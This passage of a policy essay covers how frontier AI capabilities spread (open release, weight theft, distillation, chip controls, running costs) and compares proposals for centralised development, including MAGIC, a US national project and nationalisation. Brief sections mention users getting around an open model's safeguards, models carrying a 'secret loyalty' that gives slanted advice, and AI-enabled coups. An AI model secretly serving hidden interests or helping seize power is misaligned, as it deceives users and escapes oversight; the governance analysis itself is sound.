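The true gap is probably larger than most of these estimates. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively, which would inflate their scores. More importantly, all these measurements count from when a closed model is released or at least announced. Closed developers finish their models before that, and they do not always release the best ones. If a company holds a model for three months before releasing it, an open model that matches it is three months further behind than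 it appears. But that extra time helps defenders only if the company uses it to fix vulnerabilities or gives other defenders early access.

Forecasters disagree about whether the gap will narrow. A 2026 brief from MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, argues that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so cheaply trained "meek" models will approach the performance of the best. If so, closing the frontier will protect people less and less. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, predicted in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026) that open models would fall further behind in general ability, though he was more optimistic about narrow fields such as coding.

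The evidence so far doesn't favour either forecast. The gap Epoch measured in general capabilities grew by a month between its two measurements, while the gap AISI measured in computer security shrank and then stabilised. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI tested Kimi on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held", although openly available models had become much better at hacking in the meantime.

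### Open release

Publishing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread its capabilities, because anyone who downloads them avoids the whole cost of training. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it called it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits, programs that use software flaws to break into systems, on its own. Five months later, Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that this model was also strong at building complete exploits without help, and that users could easily get around its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for computer security.

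Open release is slowed mainly by the developer's own caution. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. Such delays give outsiders a few weeks to test the model while the company can still withdraw it, but nothing forces a developer to wait. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

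Centralised development would close this route wherever the central project had a legal monopoly, because the project could decline to publish its weights and nobody else in its territory would have frontier weights to publish. But a government could also close it by licensing releases, without merging any companies.

### Theft

A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without any of the developer's controls. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the RAND Corporation (Nevo et al., 2024), divides protection against this into five security levels. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal gangs and insiders. The fourth should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth their top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues judged that keeping out the most capable attackers would take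 much more investment.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how secure the companies are today. Anthropic fixed at least 18,000 security issues this autumn, which suggests how many weaknesses a large developer can have.

A single project would have fewer systems to guard than five competing companies, and a government would be more willing to lend it counter-intelligence staff. But it would also be a very attractive target, and one successful theft could give the thief every frontier capability. Merging the companies reduces the risk of theft only if the project is much better protected than the separate companies were.

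### Distillation

Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because a developer can ask a strong model many questions and train another model on the answers. In an early success for training on another model's output, Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The Phi models matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters, according to *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024).

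Closed developers usually forbid customers from training other models on their models' answers, and they can shut down accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Neither measure is strong, because the questions may resemble ordinary heavy use, a banned customer can return under another name or through a reseller, and an American company may struggle to enforce a contract in a Chinese court.

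Developers can also make the output less useful for training. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable to a copier because it shows how to reach an answer. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* that Anthropic now conceals Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation. Copiers can still collect the final answers, though, and honest customers can no longer check the reasoning for mistakes.

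Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. In his April essay, Lambert thought it helped them keep pace on benchmarks, but not necessarily by much. If he is right, even a perfect defence against distillation would not greatly lengthen the gap.

Having only one frontier developer would not stop distillation, because customers who buy access to a model could still train their own models on its answers. It might make enforcement easier, since a customer banned by the only supplier could not go to a competitor. To stop distillation completely, the developer would have to restrict access to its models, which it could do whether or not it had rivals.

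### Independent development and chip controls

The access effect lets rivals catch up without copying anything. Governments can slow them by limiting their supply of chips, as the United States has done with China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The controls have not fully cut China off from advanced chips. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in foreign data centres to use Nvidia chips they could not import. To address this, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies,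 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026).

Developers can also make do with fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2.788 million hours of chip time, despite export controls that limited its access to the best hardware. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with an earlier version of the controls.

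Some of these savings are available at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several training improvements on small models and found that those that work at every scale delivered as much as 3.5 times the performance per unit of computing. Others made small models worse and helped only as the models grew. Chip controls do little to stop the first kind from spreading, but they keep the second kind out of reach of developers with little computing power. Because the experiments used very small models, they are better evidence of which improvements depend on scale than of how large the savings are at the frontier.

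A follower can need much less computing than the developer it is catching up with. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. In Epoch's data, the two models have similar scores on the general index, 148 and 150, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as many operations to train (about 6.6 × 10²⁵, compared with 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi).

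Ordinary progress in algorithms would explain only a small part of this. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves every 8.4 months. At that pace, Moonshot would have needed about 1.6 times less computing than OpenAI. The rest must have other causes, such as ideas learned from competitors, distillation, unusually good engineering or heavy tuning to the benchmarks. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the comparison suggests that open models would be further behind if every developer had to discover everything for itself.

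Chip controls may still slow the spread of frontier capabilities. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to foreign data centres. Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model, so a delay that long could considerably widen the gap between open and closed models. The rule is only a few weeks old, so no measurement shows its effect yet.

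A central project would stop independent frontier development inside its own territory, where one authority could control who buys chips in large numbers. It would have no such power abroad, so stopping frontier development there would still depend on chip controls, as it does now with several American companies competing.

### Training across many small sites

Chip controls, inspections and legal compute thresholds all rely on the assumption that training a dangerous model takes a large, visible data centre. Kembery calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm. It suits regulators because large data centres are easy to find, few companies can afford them, and the amount of computing gives an early indication of what a model will be able to do.

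Developers normally keep thousands of training chips close together because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. If researchers can make groups of chips work longer between exchanges and share less data, a developer could train a model across several smaller sites linked by ordinary networks. Some sites might be in different countries, and each might look like any other commercial data centre and need not be big enough to prompt an inspection.

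Falling training costs add to the problem. Kembery quotes a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, training a model in 2029 to match the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car and require little hardware, whether in one place or several.

There is no settled countermeasure. Kembery suggests overseeing decentralised computing as well as large data centres, and protecting the algorithms and data that a hidden developer would need. He acknowledges that these measures have limits and raise ethical difficulties, since monitoring every modest cluster of chips would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few giant ones. For now this route matters less than the others, because somebody who wants a capable model in secret can download one, but it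 would matter more if governments stopped open release. Centralising development would not close this route, and might encourage its use by outlawing the visible alternatives.

### The cost of using a model

A model with free weights still costs money to run, and Lambert argued in the Interconnects essay that this limits the danger from an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. Such a model would give the best attackers better tools, he wrote, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He guessed that a model of that class might have eight trillion parameters, and that running it would take around 100 H100 chips at about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could pay for this than could download the weights.

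The objection is right about very large models. However, a hostile state or a successful criminal gang could easily afford $10,000 a day, and the open models that arrived later in the year were much cheaper to run than Lambert had supposed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes it as surprising that "such a small model" could match the leading public American ones. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 build a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 in computing. In AISI's July tests, one long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

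Training a model with a given capability and using that capability are both getting cheaper. Cheaper training lets more developers produce a dangerous model, while cheaper use lets more people run one and make more attempts for the same money. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Its earlier research found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

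A single project controls who trains frontier models, so it can prevent cheaper training from producing new frontier developers in its territory. It can do very little about the cost of using weights that others have already published. Lambert's argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about the first months after a large model's release, but becomes less so as the model gets cheaper to use.

Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after GLM-5.3's release and a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October. He accepts that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that had caused alarm in April. He still largely believes that an accidental release of Mythos would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster, but he is "nervous about it". He notes that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to lure people to a website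 that uses it. This defends open models better than the argument from running costs, because it applies even when a capability is cheap. But it only addresses how much harm proliferation causes, and GLM-5.3 had shown that proliferation could happen within months.

### Restricting one provider

In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that controlling access to one company's model does not control the capability, because other people can reach it in other ways. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected defenders, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, soon reported comparable results with older open-weight models on the same software. The firms had many models work in parallel, which made up for the weakness of each one. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its system Fugu, which coordinates several models in a similar way, matched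 Mythos.

These cases show that counting only the strongest single model can underestimate the capabilities available to the public. But finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack, and repeating a discovery is easier than making it. Ho (2026) concluded in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly test building exploits. The imitators may have matched Mythos on part of the job and remained well behind on the rest.

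A restriction that lasts only a few months can still be worthwhile. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each one they fixed before GLM-5.3 came out was one fewer for attackers to use. R Street's argument is strong against people who expect a restriction to contain a capability permanently, but weaker against those who want a head start and have a plan for using it.

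Centralising development instead of restricting access would not avoid the objection, because the security firms used models that were already public, and comparable models would stay open under the proposal. Regulators would have to consider what people can do with several ordinary models working together, as well as what each can do alone.

### Developers outside American law

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, by Raschka's count, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced the gap to 64 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. If the United States had banned open release that week, the best downloadable model in the world would have stayed the same. Such a ban would mostly affect developers who prefer American models or are not allowed to use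 Chinese ones.

Chinese developers are sometimes further behind American ones than headlines suggest. R Street puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models, but doesn't name the test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for computer security at the time, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. But GLM-5.3 followed within months, and Z.ai has been developing this line of models since 2021, so it would be unwise to assume Chinese developers will run out of ideas.

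R Street concludes that American restrictions push users towards Chinese models. It expects developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi to use whatever is available instead of waiting for Washington to settle its policy. This is a real drawback, and it grows with the number of models a government restricts. If the government restricted only the few most dangerous models, most of these developers would lose nothing they needed.

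The supply of Chinese open models also depends on Beijing. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

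As drafted, the list would probably not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights, but it could let the Chinese government delay or block a particular release. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China therefore already has the beginnings of a system for reviewing what its developers send abroad. If the two governments wanted to keep a specific dangerous capability out of open models, each could restrict its own companies without first merging them into a single project.

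## Forms that centralised development could take

People who want to centralise frontier AI want very different institutions. Some want governments to run one laboratory and outlaw the rest, while others want a government to buy stakes in the existing companies. One blueprint for a joint government project would add a laboratory without closing any. We can compare these designs by asking who owns the project, who may no longer compete with it, who gets the benefits, who can stop it, and what people would have to agree on before it started.

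### One project for the world

The strictest design is a treaty organisation with a monopoly, much like the international atomic authority proposed in 1946. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests that member states jointly support a single, highly secure laboratory, and that nobody else be allowed to train advanced AI.

Everyone else, including companies in the member countries, would have to keep their training runs below a fixed amount of computing. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Governments would order cloud providers, which already track how much computing their customers use, to stop larger runs, and members would check each other's enforcement. Later, members would also track advanced chips, and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

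All the signatories would share the benefits. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, such as finding medical treatments, because it costs almost nothing to share a discovery with one more country. It would move on to powerful general-purpose systems only if the earlier ones proved safe enough. Any country could join, which would give smaller states a say in AI development that they lack today. But MAGIC would hire researchers more selectively, because hiring from everywhere makes leaks more likely.

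MAGIC also has a rule for stopping. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe models that were no more capable than existing ones, which in 2023 meant roughly GPT-4. If they succeeded, they would slowly increase the models' capability. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would make that decision or how member states would vote on it.

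They admit that many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety research than the single group in this design. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure.

Getting the treaty signed would be the hardest part, and the proposal does not address political feasibility. Under the proposal, the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then turn their bans into a treaty. The American government has shown no interest. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*.

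### One national project

A single country could centralise development without a treaty. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the project is a good idea.

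The US government would directly control the project, and might not need to nationalise or ban the project's competitors. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used this power to reserve enough chips for its own project, no other American developer could train a frontier model, though developers abroad still could. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether the Act would allow this use, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

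The project is mainly intended to strengthen national security by getting AGI before America's adversaries do. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its leaders to plan early how to use that advantage without violence, while respecting other countries' sovereignty and giving them no reason to retaliate. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

She also describes how people could stop the project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of what the AI systems may do. Both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, researchers would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue.

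The board could use these powers only if bad news reached it quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the project had increased its computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing from CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

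These safeguards do not fit easily with the Commission's proposal, whose stated purpose is to win a race. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to keep authoritarian states from using AI to dominate the world, but she says the leaders must be willing to abandon the race if they find strong evidence that they cannot build AGI safely. A government that had justified a huge budget by the need to beat China would find this hard.

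### A partnership of allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI*, puts a joint project at the end of a longer programme. He describes four institutions, and the first three could supervise competing companies without merging them:

1. National regulators would assess the risks of large training runs beforehand, and in time could refuse permission to train or release a model.
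2. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would coordinate the national systems and monitor compliance.
3. A chips agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together in highly secure facilities.

The partnership would start with a pilot and grow if the pilot went well. It would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries only after it had grown. Competitors could therefore continue for quite a long time, provided they followed the rules. Belfield expects building all four institutions could take years or decades, which is slow compared with recent AI progress, but the early stages would be useful even if the last were never reached.

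Access to chips is both the reward for taking part and the main means of enforcement. Belfield thinks this could work because the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear goods. Each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. He says the programme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres less important.

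Forethought has also become more interested in this kind of coalition. Its 2024 work leaned against a single Western project, but Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project that several governments sponsor and oversee, preferably democracies including the United States. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought expects such a project to bring less racing and better security than regulated private companies would, but also less innovation and a greater danger that somebody abuses the power it concentrates. It would be easier to set up than a UN-led project and less likely to get stuck in the Security Council, but it would have less legitimacy and would probably leave China outside and still racing.

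### A joint project of middle powers

Countries that cannot reach the frontier alone have a different reason to work together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers" share the cost of building their own advanced AI. These countries have good researchers and some computing capacity, but too little to sustain a frontier programme. They would fall behind if they avoided American and Chinese AI, but if they bought it, their supplier could cut them off, copy their data or raise the price.

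Member states would own the project jointly by contributing money or in-kind support, and would share licences for its models. Their companies would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models and could build products on them. Appointed managers would run the project day to day under the members' oversight. The founders would have to agree on their contributions, who may use the results, and how to make decisions without unanimous agreement.

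A new project that left existing developers free to compete would add another frontier developer rather than centralise development. In the race model, adding a sixth team to five equally hostile ones lowers the safety level from 0.20 to 0.17. Abecassis and colleagues hope such a project would instead improve safety, because a reputation for responsible development could attract leading researchers and push other laboratories to compete for them by developing AI responsibly too. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as either coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people from countries such as Canada and France who now work in the United States, and they may not want to return.

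Money is a more serious obstacle. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, though it warns that these figures are unreliable. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to computing infrastructure, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. OpenAI alone already had the equivalent of more than three times as many chips at the end of 2025, although newer chips will each do more. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could not match American spending at first, and want it to look for new methods that need less computing.

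### Nationalisation

Nationalisation became a serious topic in American politics in 2026, but the word covered several quite different plans. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half the stock of the major AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund for the American people, and argues for going further. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares to the government under a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", and that Anthropic was staying out.

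These plans are mainly about who gets the money. If the government owned half of each of five competing companies, there would still be five competing companies. As a common owner, it might care less about which company won, which would reduce their rivalry, but it would have to use its votes to make them cooperate. The plans would centralise development only if the government took control and ran the companies as one.

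Other arguments are about control. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) note that the founders of both companies had promised to develop AI more responsibly than Google or Meta, and argue that market incentives then captured them too. They think public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of profit. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. This argument is close to the safety argument for centralising, and it supports government control of the models far more than a government share of the profits.

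Even Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the idea:

- In June, Fortune (2026) called a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". It thought Sanders's plan was better on this point, because a tax payable in stock would at least collect the shares before the companies spent more money.
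- Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, thinks ownership would turn the government from a regulator into an investor that wants profits, and would lead to cronyism, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.
- R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs.
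- Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left that AI is a tool for cheapening labour and concentrating power, whoever owns it.

Bloomberg's objection matters most for safety. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a model. A full takeover would reduce the pressure for profit, but the same government would then both build and inspect the models. R Street's history is a reason to be sceptical of claims that a new technology needs central control, but it can't show whether this technology is more dangerous than the earlier ones.

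### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes nearly the reverse of nationalisation: keeping AGI development in private companies, letting people and governments worldwide buy shares, and making it hard for any government to seize the companies.

Bostrom's main example is a single American corporation. Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes each might go only to founders, other key parties or citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could buy stakes up to some limit, perhaps 20% for any one country. Bostrom hopes that a country with a share of the profits and some say in decisions would be less willing to join a dangerous race.

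The United States, as host, could still block a product or halt the development of more advanced models until the corporation met its safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the corporation, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their stakes. The corporation could also place data centres in several other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

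The model has two versions. In the first, governments help one corporation build a large lead, for example by restricting its competitors' access to chips and allowing it to buy those competitors. This centralises development under private ownership. In the second, several companies compete, which Bostrom says is close to the present situation. He favours neither, but notes that a weakness of the second is that if one company declines to make a harmful product, another may make it instead.

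He also argues that private ownership would be fairer to the world than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. For the government project, he generously assumes that all Americans benefit equally and nobody else gets anything. Since Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

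The comparison is less favourable to Bostrom's model than it seems, since both figures show extreme inequality and most of the world's people own almost no stock. Bostrom replies that pension funds, charities and governments could invest on their behalf, and that taxes on the profits would pay for public services. He also doubts that voters would really control a government project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

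The model requires less agreement than any treaty because it uses existing companies and property law. But the shareholders would lose a great deal of money in a long halt, and spreading the shares more widely would give more people a reason to oppose one.

### The designs compared

| Design | Owner | Who may not compete | Who benefits | Who can stop it | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
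| MAGIC | Treaty members | Anyone above a computing limit | All signatories | The consortium, if it cannot prove safety | A treaty, probably including the US and China |
| US national project | US government | American rivals, through control of chips | The US, mainly in security | An expert board, if Congress creates one | Action by the president, probably with Congress |
| Allied partnership | The US, allies and companies | Unlicensed developers, and later all separate frontier projects | Members, with wider sharing intended | Governments and regulators | Regulation, then a pilot project |
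| Middle-power project | Member states | Nobody | Members and their companies | Members, for their own project only | Shares of cost, control and licences |
| Half-nationalisation | US government and private investors | Nobody | The American public and other shareholders | The government, as owner and regulator | Legislation |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Nobody, or rivals of one favoured company | Shareholders and taxpayers | The host government | Promises not to seize the companies |

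Only MAGIC would end the race between countries as well as the race between companies, and it requires the agreement that is hardest to reach. The national project needs the least foreign cooperation, but it would not end the race between countries. Belfield's partnership could eventually do more than the national project, though only after its members had reached an understanding with China.

### Whether a single project could be safe

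Removing the competition helps only if somebody knows how to use the extra time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, thinks nobody does. In a September 2025 post, its president, Nate Soares, imagines that the world has put all frontier development into one project under tight international controls and banned the rest. He writes that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die" (MIRI, 2025).

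Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky explain the objection more fully in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare an international project to a collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold any better together than apart. In the race model, a lone team can choose to be completely safe, but if MIRI is right, no team can do that yet.

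One reply is that a single project could wait until it did, since nobody could legally overtake a worldwide monopoly. MAGIC would stop if it could not prove its systems safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse's board could refuse to approve the next training run.

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that the people in charge would keep waiting. A director might have to reject thousands of research proposals over several decades while enthusiastic scientists promised a cure for cancer. Soares and Yudkowsky point to two disasters in 1986. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts had failed, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession. They argue that another delay would have been embarrassing in both cases. They add that they know less about institutions than about AI.

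We cannot tell from two disasters how often organisations give in to this kind of pressure, because cancelled tests and launches are rarely remembered. But if MIRI is right about the danger, giving in even once in a hundred times would be catastrophic. The reply is therefore strongest for a project that must stop unless outsiders accept its evidence of safety, and weaker for one whose staff, budget and reputation all depend on producing better models.

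Whether a centralised project could wait also depends on who is left outside it. If a national project waited, foreign developers would catch up. If MIRI is wrong and researchers could make advanced AI safe in a few years, a project would need to wait far less time than Soares and Yudkowsky fear. Even if MIRI is right, its objection supports halting development first rather than leaving it to competition, since five competing companies would have the same gap in their knowledge and less time to fill it.

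### A global project as a way out of a halt

MAGIC would introduce a ban and a global project together, but the project could also come later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. One of its conditions for ending the agreement is the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

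In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit the amount of computing used to train any model, and to raise the limit once they meet some condition. He asks whether creating a global project would be a good condition. The project could then go above the old limit, but he assumes that everybody else would still have to obey it, so the halt on larger training runs would turn into centralised development.

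Finke compares seven kinds of condition by asking whether each tracks the real danger, whether everyone can tell when countries have met it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. The global project scores high on being easy to confirm, because everyone could see whether it existed. It scores only medium on tracking the danger, because founding a project does not make AI safe. The project would let its members spend more on safety, but they would still have to decide when to continue and when to stop.

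The project scores low on sovereignty and precedent. It might become more powerful than any of the countries that created it, so governments would have reason not to want it. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the halt in force by refusing to join.

A condition based on progress in safety research and society's readiness scores higher on tracking the danger than the global project does, but it is harder to verify. Finke recommends deferring the choice with a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the countries could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the halt by two years or let it lapse. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

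There is little experience to build on. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed defines when its problem would count as solved and the treaty could end. They mostly set time limits or rules for leaving.

### What each design leaves open

The proposals by Belfield and by Hausenloy and colleagues are the most specific about what other developers could still do, and both use a compute threshold. Under MAGIC, the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, anyone could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, and other models below the threshold. Under Belfield's scheme, developers training below 10²⁶ operations would be exempt from the heavier rules for frontier models.

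By Epoch's estimates, the training compute of both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 falls between these two limits, so MAGIC would have forbidden both models, while Belfield's threshold would not have applied to either.

The limits would also move in opposite directions. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it still affects only the few largest training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs as algorithms improved. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, MAGIC's limit would have had to fall about 23-fold between October 2023 and December 2026, to roughly 4 × 10²² operations. Belfield's open tier would grow as the frontier advanced, while MAGIC's would stay at about the same level of capability, although enforcing its limit would require inspecting ever smaller training runs.

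The other designs leave more undecided. Using the Defense Production Act to reserve chips would stop frontier training outside the government project, but would not by itself settle which smaller models people could publish. The middle-power blueprint would not close off any development, and would let its founders decide whether to license their own models, run them centrally or release them openly. Taking half of a company's shares would not change what it may release. Bostrom leaves the rules on safety and release to governments.

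Even the two numerical limits apply only to training, so a government that wanted to keep a particular model from spreading would also need a rule about publishing its weights.

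## Concentrated power and whether the safety gains outweigh it

The fifth premise of the argument for centralising is that the safety gains outweigh the danger of concentrated power. A single project might be less likely to lose control of its AI by accident. But if the AI worked as intended, the people running the project could more easily use it against everyone else.

### How a single project would gain power

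Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined this trade-off when they analysed whether the West should have only one AGI project. A merged project would have more computing power, money and staff than any of the companies had alone. It would also lose its best-informed critics. A rival developer employs people who understand frontier models, and it benefits from exposing a competitor's misconduct. Regulators and journalists would remain, but few have that expertise.

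Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models, because customers can go elsewhere. A commenter on Forethought's analysis objected that a monopolist would want to sell too, and at much higher prices. The authors agreed, but replied that a project with a large lead could charge a lot for its weaker models and keep the strongest for itself.

Competing companies don't always release their best models either. The R Street Institute noted that Anthropic held Mythos back from the public at first because it considered the model too powerful to release immediately. Competition therefore guarantees less access than Forethought suggests, at least when a company thinks a model is too dangerous to sell.

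A single project would also be closer to the government. Any frontier developer will probably work with the US government, but several companies would have to share the president's limited attention, and each would keep some independence. A single project would get all of that attention, along with access to the state's other resources. One commenter started writing a similar analysis but gave up weighing the advantages, because they expected the Trump administration to put somebody in charge who ignored the dangers. People who trust this administration have a similar problem, since a later president would inherit the project.

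Finally, centralisation would make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because fewer outside experts would be able to detect it. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has trained it to serve their own interests while it appears to serve its users, for example by giving subtly slanted advice. Forethought notes that centralisation could also reduce this risk, because fierce competition gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that might catch a secret loyalty.

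### From controlling AI to controlling a country

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They consider AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons design, political strategy, persuasion and hacking. They do not estimate how many people would attempt a coup.

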